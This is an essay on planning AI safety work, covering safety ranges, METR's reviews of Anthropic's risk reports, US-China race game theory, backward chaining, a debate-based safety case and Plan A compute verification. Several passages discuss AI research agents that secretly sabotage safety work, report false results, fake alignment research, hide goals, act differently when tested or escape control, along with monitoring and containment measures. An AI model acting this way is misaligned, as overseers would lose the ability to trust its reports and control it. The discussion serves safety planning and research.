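Carlsmith then imagines AI capability as a single line. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or used so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and use safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and three "security factors" determine whether it stays there. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation locates the frontier and the edge of the range, and capability restraint holds the frontier back when necessary. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with toxic slime on its walls. The explorers need a lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it, and the patience to stand still until they have cleared the way.

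An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which factor is weakest. Suppose a company's frontier stands at 100 and its safety range ends at 110. If the frontier rises by 5 points a month and the edge of the range by 3, the 10-point margin disappears in five months. The company could keep its margin by speeding up safety research to 5 points a month or slowing its models' progress to 3.

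If the company's estimates of the margin can be wrong by as much as 6 points, it has to stop as soon as the estimated margin falls to 6 to be sure of staying safe. That will be after two months if the estimates happen to be accurate. Better tests that cut the possible error to 2 points would let it continue safely for four months. But if the company intends to go on whatever the tests show, better tests won't change what it does, and the money for them would do more good if spent on securing a law or an agreement that made the company stop.

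A shortfall in safety progress calls mostly for technical work, such as shaping an AI's motives or restricting what a rogue AI could do. A shortfall in risk evaluation calls for better tests and for people with enough access to run them. Restraint depends mostly on law, diplomacy and company policy. Carlsmith adds "backdrop capacity", meaning how well a civilisation functions in general, because it affects all three. He also stresses that one careful company is not enough, since another may have a narrower safety range or worse tests.

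Critics of the model object that safety depends on much more than how capable an AI is. Carlsmith agrees that capability has many dimensions, and says the model extends to them if people think of avoiding unsafe regions instead of staying below a line. Critics also find the safety range ambiguous, because it could mean what a company could build safely if it did everything right, or what it would build safely with its real staff and deadlines. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that a developer able to build something safely may still choose an unsafe way, but leaves this out to keep the model simple. The realistic meaning is useful for a diagnosis because a company that knows how to be safe but doesn't bother needs different help from one that doesn't know how.

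Another objection is that the frontier and the range do not move independently. Training a model to follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful, and a more useful model brings in money to build the next one. Carlsmith accepts that they are linked, but still finds it natural to think of safety as having to keep up with growing capability. This seems a fair defence as long as planners estimate a project's effects on both safety and capability before calling it safety progress.

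The model also leaves out who evaluates the risk, who hears about it and why they would act on it. Carlsmith considers this too much detail for a simple model. A diagnosis has to include it, because a correct warning does no good unless it reaches someone with the power to stop.

### What METR's review points to

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk as of July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they were much less persuaded by Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"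 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also starts from limited ability, arguing first that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which roughly means skill at doing harm unnoticed. Its other claims cover alignment and safeguards. Anthropic considers its defences only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have severe hidden misalignment that affected all its behaviour.

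If a model is safe only because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safety disappears as models improve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail. The overall risk is 0.04%. If the chance that a later model could cause a catastrophe is 50% and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2%, which is fifty times higher. To bring it back to 0.04%, the company would have to, for example, cut the chance of misalignment to 1% and the failure rate of its safeguards to 8%.

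People may also not notice when models become too capable for their weakness to protect anyone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to one commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models now score so highly on the company's best task-based tests of research ability that the tests are no longer informative. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

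In Carlsmith's terms, the most urgent shortfall seems to be in risk evaluation. Jurkovic and colleagues found that the evidence was not enough to confidently rule out dangerous misalignment in the models, though they did not find that the models were dangerously misaligned. The real safety range may therefore be wide or narrow. On this basis, a funder might answer BlueDot's six questions as follows.

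| Question | Draft answer |
|---|---|
| Problem | An AI that does research inside its developer's company secretly sabotages safety work or escapes control |
| Success | Developers can show that a model able to do this would not, or that they would catch it, and outsiders can check the evidence |
| Today | Weakness is the main protection, and tests of weakness are losing their value |
| Biggest obstacle | Too little evidence of safety would still count if the models were strong |
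| Approach | Test the other protections now, while a failure costs little |
| Next 6 to 12 months | Engineers train some models to sabotage work and hide them among ordinary ones. A separate team, which doesn't know which is which, tries to find them. Before the trial, the company states what detection rate it needs and which uses of its next model it will delay if the team falls short |

The last answer includes some restraint, because a failed trial would otherwise change nothing. The diagnosis also makes it a low priority to prove further that today's models cannot do catastrophic harm, since METR already accepts this. Capability tests are still worth running to warn if that changes. One weakness of the proposed trial is that a model trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident.

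The review only partly supports this diagnosis. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their work is good evidence that Anthropic's argument has gaps, but weaker evidence about how well its safeguards work. However, METR (2026) had already questioned in March 2026 whether the company's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because a model that knows it is being tested may behave differently.

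A rival diagnosis is that the obstacle is who holds power. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. On this view, better trials would still leave Anthropic judging itself, and the funder should push for a regulator with legal powers.

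Gyges is right about authority, and later events partly support him. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers advance faster. Readers got METR's conclusions about risk but couldn't check much of the reasoning. But a regulator would also need a test that distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones, and it would have little to enforce until somebody built one. The funder could reasonably pay for the trials first and insist on publishing the detection rates.

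### Other people's incentives

A company's incentives stand in the way as much as any missing test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes its theory of change as a "race to the top", in which a company raises the industry's standard by showing that responsible development is possible. He says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin lists behaviour that seems to conflict with caution. His list includes making deals for $500 billion of computing power and removing commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replies by listing costly things Anthropic has done for safety, such as adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

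Both lists can be accurate. Together they suggest that Anthropic will give up a lot for safety as long as it can remain among the leading AI developers. A plan can therefore include asking it to fund the sabotage trials, but should not depend on it dropping out of the race on its own, especially now that it has withdrawn its promise to stop.

Governments may face a similar problem with one another. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, questions the common belief that a race between two countries must be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by rushing no matter what the other does. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

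The country's best choice also depends on how much it values each kind of future. Suppose a future it leads is worth 100 to it, a shared future 70, a future its rival leads 40, and extinction 0. If both go slowly, it can expect 90% of 70, or 63. If both rush, suppose each has an even chance of being first.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 33 |

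Each side's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. In this case the obstacle is distrust, and inspectors who reassure both sides might be enough to overcome it.

But if the country values a shared future at 50 instead of 70, going slowly together is worth only 45, and it will rush even if its rival is certain to hold back. Its leaders would then need a better share of the benefits, or a penalty for rushing, to go slowly. They will also rush if they believe the risk of extinction is 5% whatever anyone does, because rushing while the rival goes slowly then looks worth 95 and going slowly together only 66.5. Inspectors would not change their minds, but evidence of danger might. Carlsmith warns that real leaders may hold false beliefs of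 this kind, and that such beliefs can make the situation worse than either game.

Many AI safety plans avoid these difficulties by relying on leadership from a government that is competent, patient and mainly interested in humanity's survival. If superintelligence arrives before January 2029, the leaders dealing with it will probably be Donald Trump in the US and Xi Jinping in China. The US Department of War has recently been in open conflict with Anthropic, so anyone who proposes putting AI companies under government control has to explain why these officials would use that control to make AI safer.

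Leaders may also have personal reasons to oppose a long pause. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73. A leader of that age who expects advanced AI to produce life-extending medicines might oppose a ten-year pause because he could die before they arrive, even if he believes that rushing could kill everyone. Nobody outside their circles knows whether either man thinks this way, but a plan for a long pause could allow for this by letting work on narrow medical AI continue.

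Planners can take realism too far, since a shock like Sputnik can change what officials want. It helps to separate what will probably stay fixed, such as who is in office until 2029, from what might change, such as how dangerous officials think AI is. The foundation could learn something about what might change by asking officials and their advisers whether their government would accept inspectors if cheating were impossible. For those who say yes, the obstacle is distrust, which better inspection might overcome. If most say no, the foundation should put off the school for inspectors and find out what they would want in return for accepting inspection.

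## Working backwards from the goal to tasks

Suppose most of the officials tell the foundation that their governments would accept inspectors if nobody could cheat. The foundation then has a goal for 2032 and a diagnosis of distrust, but its staff don't know what to do next. They can work that out by backward chaining. The planner starts from the goal and asks what would have to happen just before it, then asks the same about each answer until she reaches something a particular person can do now.

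The foundation might work backwards like this. Inspectors can stop a training project within 24 hours only if the government in charge of the site has agreed to let them in. The government will agree only if it expects the inspectors to catch a rival who cheats and not to steal its own secrets. The inspectors therefore need equipment that shows what a data centre is doing without revealing how. Nobody has finished such equipment, so the foundation needs one engineer to build it and another to try to fool it, and it can start looking for them now.

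### Theories of change and theories of action

The American programmer and activist Aaron Swartz called this kind of reasoning a theory of change. He contrasted it with a theory of action, in which people start from what they already know how to do and look for a way to apply it. If a blogger and an academic want a smaller US defence budget, a theory of action leads the blogger to write a post about it and the academic to publish a paper. With a theory of change, either of them would start from Congress passing a smaller budget, which takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature. They would then ask what would win those people over. Some may hold beliefs that a smaller budget would serve, but they will need to hear this from somebody they trust. The campaigner then has to find out who that is and what would persuade them. She may end up writing a briefing for six advisers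 because they wouldn't have read a blog post.

Swartz complained that Washington was full of organisations that spend millions of dollars without thinking this through, though he granted that some of the money does good. It is easy to do the same in AI safety, where a researcher who is good at testing models will tend to conclude that the world needs more tests.

### An evaluator's chain

Someone who tests whether AI models could help a terrorist make a biological weapon might work backwards from her goal in these steps. Her high-level goal is to keep humanity from wiping itself out with AI. A test doesn't make a model safer, so her work can only help by stopping someone from building or releasing a dangerous one. For that to happen, a company or a government has to make a decision that depends on test results. She thinks companies listen to their own staff more than to outsiders, so she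 works inside one. She also thinks the company fears biological weapons enough that it might hold back a model because of them. The test she is writing this week has to give the company information about that danger that it would not otherwise have. She can review the early steps a few times a year, and check only the last two each time she starts a new test.

Her story helps her check whether her work could lead to the goal. If she can't think of even one detailed route, there may well be none. The details also give her colleagues something definite to disagree with. She isn't using the story as a forecast. It is far too specific for that, since every added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told.

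The step most likely to fail is probably getting the company to hold back. Suppose her test has a 10% chance of revealing a danger everyone else has missed, and the company has a 5% chance of acting if it does. The test then has a 0.5% chance of changing anything. Doubling its chance of revealing a danger would raise that to 1%. Moving to a company with a 50% chance of acting, or helping to pass a law that has the same effect, would raise it to 5%. She should estimate how likely the company is to act once the test has found a danger, because a frightening enough result might persuade even a reluctant company.

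A sound chain of steps from an action to the goal shows that the action could help, but not that it is the best one available. Talking to friends about the risk of extinction, for example, has a sound chain. Friends are voters, politicians pay some attention to voters, and politicians would have to approve an international agreement. But an evening spent writing to a representative might do more good than one spent talking to friends.

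### When backward chaining fails

Critics of backward chaining think that long-term planning should usually work the way good players approach chess. These players build up general advantages, such as more pieces and a safer king, and plan a specific checkmate only near the end. They don't choose a checkmate at the start and work back to the first move, because there are too many possible mates and too many positions that could come before each one. The critics think that a planner who fixes on one specific, distant outcome similarly commits herself to a path that may not exist.

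Their historical example is the Japanese navy before the Second World War. Japan had beaten Russia in 1905 by destroying its fleet at Tsushima. Japanese strategists reasoned that a war with the United States would also come down to one great battle, and they worked back from that battle to decide even which types of ship to build. They used their submarines to wear down the American fleet before the battle instead of attacking supply ships, and they protected their own supply ships poorly. The Americans had started the war with similar ideas, but after their losses at Pearl Harbor they had to improvise. They advanced from island to island, gaining a little each time, without staking the war on a battle at any particular place.

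Japan's mistake may have been to follow a single branch without considering the different ways it could lose, rather than to use backward chaining at all. Its goal was to stop Western powers from breaking up its empire. It could try to talk them out of intervening, deter them, beat them on land, or control the sea. A planner could examine every option on that list, though nobody can examine every possible checkmate. It is also possible that a decisive battle was Japan's only real chance against a country with far more industry. The United States would probably have won whichever method Japan used, so the war is weak evidence about which method is better.

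General advantage can mislead planners too. The Tet Offensive of 1968 turned much of the American public against the war, though it was a military defeat for North Vietnam and would have looked like a blunder to anyone counting troops and territory. An American planner who had listed the ways the United States could lose, and worked back from each, might have seen the danger. Advantages are hardest to recognise where people have little experience, as with superintelligence. Even in chess, which people know well, it helps to know which endings are winnable. A player who knows that a king and two knights cannot force mate against a lone king will avoid trading down to them.

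Planners can also work backwards over several time scales at once. The founders of a software company may want to sell it in five years. To do that, they need to release a successful new version this year, which requires fixing a certain bug. To fix it, they need to write a few lines of code this afternoon that log what the program is doing. They plan this afternoon's work in detail and the sale only roughly, and they don't yet plan how to fix bugs in next year's version.

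Searching from both ends saves a lot of work. Suppose a route to the goal has six steps, with ten options at each. Someone who searches from one end may have to consider a million sequences (10^6). Someone who searches three steps forward from the present and three steps back from the goal considers about 2,000 (2 × 10^3), then checks where the two sets meet.

Detailed backward chaining suits a concrete goal that has few routes to it and can be reached before circumstances change much, such as winning a committee vote in March. When the goal is distant and has many routes to it, it is better to build things that most of the routes need, such as technical staff whom officials trust. But "building general advantage" can become an excuse to carry on as before, which is what Swartz calls a theory of action. One check is to sketch three quite different routes to the goal and see whether the supposed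 advantage would help on at least two. Planners in AI safety should also ask whether it would help on the routes to disaster, because money and computing power help with nearly every plan, including reckless ones.

### Waystations

Carlsmith uses the word "waystation" for an intermediate milestone that people can plan around. The two halves of a search can naturally meet at a waystation, since one person can work out how to reach it while another works out how to get from it to the final goal.

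A global pause is one example of a waystation, and access to people with enhanced intelligence is another. MIRI's leaders favoured getting a pause first, then having people with enhanced intelligence solve alignment during it. Researchers at many AI companies have preferred a different waystation, AI systems that can do alignment research but are still weak enough to use safely. Carlsmith also lists mathematical proofs that a system has certain safety properties, and a worldwide ban on AI agents that act on their own, but not on simpler tools.

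Carlsmith thinks a good waystation makes it clear why the rest of the path becomes much easier. Some proposed waystations don't easily meet this standard. He warns that people with enhanced intelligence would not automatically be safe, because much of our comfort with human motives comes from the limits society places on what any one person can do. And AI systems that helped negotiate and monitor a pause might contribute little if the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

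### Breaking the path to disaster

A planner can also start from the catastrophe. Suppose a bomb is about to explode in a crowded room. Asking exactly how it will hurt people is more useful than chaining backwards from "nobody gets hurt", which may lead the planner to conclude that she should defuse the bomb and must first take a course to learn how. A timer will reach zero, current will flow through a circuit, the explosive will go off, and pieces of metal will hit people standing nearby with nothing in front of them. She can now stop the timer, cut the circuit, move the people or put something heavy in the way. Any one of these is enough, because a route to disaster, like a plan for success, fails if one necessary step fails.

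The researcher Richard Ngo has described one such route for AI. In it, people build systems much more intelligent than themselves, the systems pursue large, long-term goals of their own, those goals conflict with ours, and the systems gain control of the future. A researcher can ask which of these steps extra work could most easily prevent. The first is hard to prevent because companies expect to make so much money from it. The second once looked more promising, since nobody fully understands how training gives a system goals, and some useful work, such as predicting data, might not require any. But companies now train agents to pursue goals over long tasks because customers pay for it, so this step looks harder to prevent than it did a few years ago.

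This method works badly when there are many routes to disaster. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%, and closing one route only reduces it to 19%. The researcher may also have broken a link in an argument that was persuasive but wrong about where the danger lies. For instance, someone who fears an AI that rewrites its own code could spend years preventing that when the real danger comes from how the AI is trained.

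### A tree of claims

Another method is to write down the claim people would need to believe before relying on a system, then divide it into smaller claims until researchers can test each one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, did this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

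The proposed protection is to train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The top claim, that the agent will not do serious harm, rests on four others:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest once it is in use.
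4. The company uses it in a way that can tolerate some errors.

Each claim leads to research that somebody could start now. An agent could undermine the first claim by avoiding certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Researchers therefore need ways to make sure it explores properly. The second claim would fail if a dishonest debater could make an argument so long that its opponent couldn't find the flaw.

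All four claims have to be true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 41% chance that all of them were. A tree like this therefore helps a research manager notice that improving an agent's debating from 80% to 95% reliability is worth less than it seems if nobody is working on the second claim. But a tree can still be missing a necessary claim even when every branch has been filled in.

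### Proxy tasks, and how purposes get lost

Technical researchers can't experiment on the AI systems that worry people most until those systems exist, so they have to practise on something else. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, discusses how to choose it. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Many researchers in the field had hoped to work out the complete mechanism of a network, but Nanda's team was disappointed with the progress, including its own.

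The team now proposes that a project begin with a "North Star", meaning a valuable stepping stone towards AGI going well, and then choose a proxy task that gives measurable feedback. The North Star might be the ability to tell whether a model is hiding its aims. For the proxy task, one group trains a model to pursue a secret goal and another group has to identify it. A researcher with a new technique can then compare it with simply questioning the model. If questioning works just as well, there is not yet a reason to use the technique.

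Without a task like this, researchers can lose sight of the purpose a sub-goal was meant to serve. Nanda's team saw this happen with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into parts that people can label. Researchers worked hard to improve scores such as how accurately the parts rebuilt the original activity. But when the team tried the tools on a practical task, detecting harmful requests, a simpler method did better.

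A proxy task can also replace the goal it was meant to serve. A team that spends three years finding secret goals may become expert only at finding planted ones, and the proposed sabotage trial has the same weakness. The same thing happens to organisations. Swartz's campaigner probably wanted a smaller defence budget for a further reason, such as preventing wars. If she founds a group to cut the budget and diplomacy later turns out to prevent more wars, the group will find it hard to change course because its staff, donors and name are all tied to cutting the budget. It therefore helps to ask what would make supporters abandon a sub-goal, just as one would for a high-level goal. She could write down her answer at the start and have an outsider check once a year whether those conditions have been met.

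### Plan A: from 2040 to a network tap

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is probably the most detailed backward chain published for AI. It tells a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Axios's *First look* (2026), the group's Thomas Larsen contrasted development over "maybe a decade or so" with the single year he fears.

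The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, gives a shorter account in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The table starts at the end of the story and works back to the present.

| Step, latest first | What it needs just before | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 2040: AI systems that people have good reason to trust take final control of things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows | A solution to alignment | Researchers may wrongly believe they have one |
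| Mid-2030s: both countries pause at AI as capable as the best human experts, and use it to study alignment | Data centres that can hold AI nobody fully trusts | The AI may fake its research |
| Early 2030s: both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate | Each can see that the other is obeying the limit | Somebody may run a secret project |
| About 2030: nearly all AI chips are in data centres that both countries audit | A signed deal, and devices that show what the chips are doing | One government or both may refuse |
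| Now: engineers develop the devices | Money, test sites, and a decision about what the devices must prove | The decision may come too late |

The pause depends on guards and limited network connections more than on the AI's good intentions. Data would leave each building so slowly that stealing a model over the network would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Alexander says none of this would contain a true superintelligence, which is why the two countries stop before building one.

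The 2040 date also comes from working backwards. The AI Futures Project expects any deal to decay. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted about two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. The project's forecasters think the two countries making the deal could track down about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the remaining chips would take more than a decade to become decisive. Controls on data centres would also weaken as algorithms and chips improved, as they would under a moratorium. Together, these set a rough upper limit on how long the work can take, although the plan lets the pause continue if alignment remains unsolved.

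The verification devices are at the near end of the chain. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one design. A network tap records the data passing between chips and stores a digital fingerprint of it, so any later change to the record would create a mismatch. Separate computers with no outside connection evaluate the evidence, partly by rerunning pieces of the work. Neither country has to trust the other's chips, but inspectors have to make sure the wiring is right and nobody tampers with it.

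The auditors only need to rerun a random sample of the recorded work. If a cheat hides forbidden training in 1% of the recorded pieces and the auditors rerun 300 of them, the chance of hitting at least one forbidden piece is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This works only if the tap records everything. So an engineer might reasonably spend this month testing whether it misses any traffic when the network runs at full speed, and she could trace that task back to the goal for 2040.

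Alexander says the devices will take one to two years, though he has also recommended grants to organisations that build them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, is a little more cautious. It concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The first set of hardware would cost less than $10 billion, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. That is small compared with what AI companies spend on computing power.

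*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* asks engineers for equipment that would let an existing data centre prove that it only runs finished models and trains no new ones, and for auditing tools that protect companies' secrets. But a group already building such tools reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it needs guidance from companies and governments about which claims matter most. A device that proves a data centre is running a particular approved model may be no use for proving that a training run follows an agreed recipe. The next useful task may therefore be to ask somebody in government which claims they need verified, before building the hardware.

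### Whether the chain would hold

*Plan A* puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these figures give a 4–17% chance that the world follows this path and avoids catastrophe. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, whose first reaction was that too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that this reflected a hard problem more than a bad plan.

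The verification devices would still be valuable if the chain stopped halfway, which is useful to know when deciding whether to work on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that would also need ways to check compliance, because it would limit the size of training projects and track chips. Verification passes the test for a general advantage because it is part of routes that otherwise compete.

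Other parts of Plan A could make things worse if left unfinished. Under the deal, countries would keep building chips while rules prevented their use in the most dangerous research. If the deal collapsed, everyone could redirect those chips at once and race faster than before, a problem the researcher Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times less computing power would make a runaway improvement in AI about six times slower. If the relation also held in the other direction, ten times more would make it about six times faster. Kokotajlo proposes agreeing in advance to destroy the data centres built after the deal if it collapses, but a government might not destroy its most valuable buildings in the middle of a crisis. Limiting the number of chips from the beginning looks safer, and the AI Futures Project lists this among the variations it would like somebody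 to work out.

It is also unclear whether the two governments would sign. Alexander argues that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is behind. By the same reasoning, the United States would give up a lead, and critics doubt that either country would accept second place. The plan also calls for "total research transparency", meaning companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models. A METR staff member, in *total research transparency would be nice*, calls this a very tall order because it would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead. The writer expects a more limited system of outside auditors, which METR is trying to prototype.

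Many people reject Plan A's premise that superintelligence is coming soon. Mowshowitz disagrees with them but concedes that, if they are right, they should oppose anything like Plan A. The writer Ramez Naam accepts that the plan is well-intentioned but thinks its controls on computing violate the spirit of constitutional protections for speech and against searches. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people who study alignment with the help of AI to converge on wrong answers and press ahead anyway. He would prefer a full shutdown, and sees some hope that attempting Plan A would persuade leaders to choose one. His objection seems the most serious for anyone who accepts the premise, because the delay is meant to give people time to find a solution, and the plan needs them to recognise whether they have found it.

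### Amodei's nearer sub-goals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes much more immediate steps through US legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and auditing, and give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The legislation would also set a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, to prevent a fully automatic loop, and include wider measures to control the pace of the most advanced development.

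He also describes one way Anthropic's "race to the top" works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This account is pleasingly specific, though the evidence is his own recollection. The process should work best for practices that harm a company less than losing good recruits would. A long delay could put a company behind the leaders, so rivals have much less reason to copy it. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure also discourages responsible practices, hence the legislation.

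Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders want an AI bill, though the White House may resist. A lobbyist could find her next step in Amodei's plan within a few weeks. Plan A needs two governments to agree on something neither has proposed.

Steps that are closer to hand may not reach far enough. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve the next one. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a wait of 14 days, and is delaying the first stage of training its own next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost too inadequate for words. He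 supposes that Anthropic's models would go through six more generations between the start of runaway improvement and the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six of 60 to 90 days to between 12 and 18 months. Even these totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Amodei himself calls the 14 days an experiment and a "first small step".

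Whether 18 months would be enough depends on how long alignment takes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Amodei's sub-goals could be sufficient if alignment needs only one extra year,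 but not if it needs ten, at least without China. No one knows how long it will take, so a planner choosing between the two chains should be suspicious of confident estimates.

Replying to Amodei's earlier essay in September, Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. The call for binding law answers part of this objection, but a leading company may still favour rules that are easier for it to follow than for its competitors.

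The two plans have become more similar. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that a US slowdown would slow China too. The METR writer especially wants to place more evaluators inside companies, as a step towards the transparency that Plan A needs. An evaluator at Anthropic who works out how to confirm that nobody used a new model for research during its first 14 days will have solved a small version of the problem that American and Chinese auditors would face.

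## Choosing which sub-goals to pursue

The foundation has worked backwards from its goal and found more sub-goals than it can afford. Besides the network tap, it could pay for a draft treaty, a school for inspectors or more evaluators inside AI companies. To choose among them, it has to estimate how likely each route is to reach the goal and how much its own money would improve the odds. It also has to check whether a sub-goal that helps one route would harm another.

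### Conditions and routes

A route that depends on many conditions can be unlikely to work even when each condition probably holds. If the conditions are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the chance that they all hold:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If eight independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Small errors in the estimates change this result a lot. It rises to 66% if each condition has a 95% chance and falls to 17% if each has an 80% chance.

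A second route can work when the first fails. If there are k independent routes and each has a chance P, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − P)^k

For three routes at 43%, that is about 82%. But routes often share a condition. A treaty, a domestic law and a voluntary agreement among companies, for example, may all depend on a few powerful people taking the danger seriously. Suppose there is a 70% chance (s) that they will, and each route still has a 43% chance overall. If the shared condition holds, each route works with probability P/s, or about 61%. The chance that at least one works is then:

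s × [1 − (1 − P/s)^3]

With three routes, the chance of success is about 66%. A fourth route would raise it only to 68%, and no number of routes could raise it above 70%, which is the chance that the shared condition holds. Raising that chance to 80% would bring the figure for three routes to 75%, so at this point the planner should probably stop adding routes and work on persuading the powerful people.

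Adding routes also spreads staff more thinly. If a field divides its people among three routes, each is less likely to work than if everyone had worked on it. Three independent routes with a 17% chance each give about a 43% chance that at least one works. If one route would have a 43% chance with everyone working on it, dividing the staff among three similar routes helps only if each keeps at least about two-fifths of that chance.

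### The eight conditions in Google DeepMind's approach

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens (2026) criticizes most plans for being "depth-first", meaning that they follow one path on which every step depends on its own condition. He wants plans with several actions that depend on different conditions, so that a plan with three actions still works if two of the conditions fail.

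His main example is the approach that Google DeepMind published in April 2025, which he considers the best plan from any leading AI company. He drafted the essay soon afterwards and says he is unsure what the companies plan now. He finds eight conditions in DeepMind's plan and says there are many more. The backups in the table are illustrations, not part of his argument.

| Condition | Possible backup |
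|---|---|
| AI improves fairly predictably, without large jumps | Apply strict safeguards to every new model, whatever people expect of it |
| Once dangerous abilities appear, there is time to develop protections | A law or agreement that lets the company wait |
| Somebody can tell what level of ability is dangerous | Set the limit far lower than seems necessary |
| Tests bring out the dangerous abilities a model has | Assume that a model has them until its developer shows otherwise |
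| The AI that helps with alignment research is aligned, or people can easily spot that it isn't, or they can use it safely anyway | The condition already contains three alternatives |
| Google spends enough computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable | A legal minimum |
| AI good enough to solve alignment does not itself threaten human survival | A long pause in which people do the research |
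| AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment in principle | None within this plan |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) identifies four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and focuses on technical work. It would be unfair to expect a technical paper to guarantee how Google will divide its computing power, but someone needs to make that guarantee. According to Dickens, the paper openly assumes that progress will be continuous, which is roughly the condition in the first row. Dickens inferred most of the other conditions from what the paper proposes.

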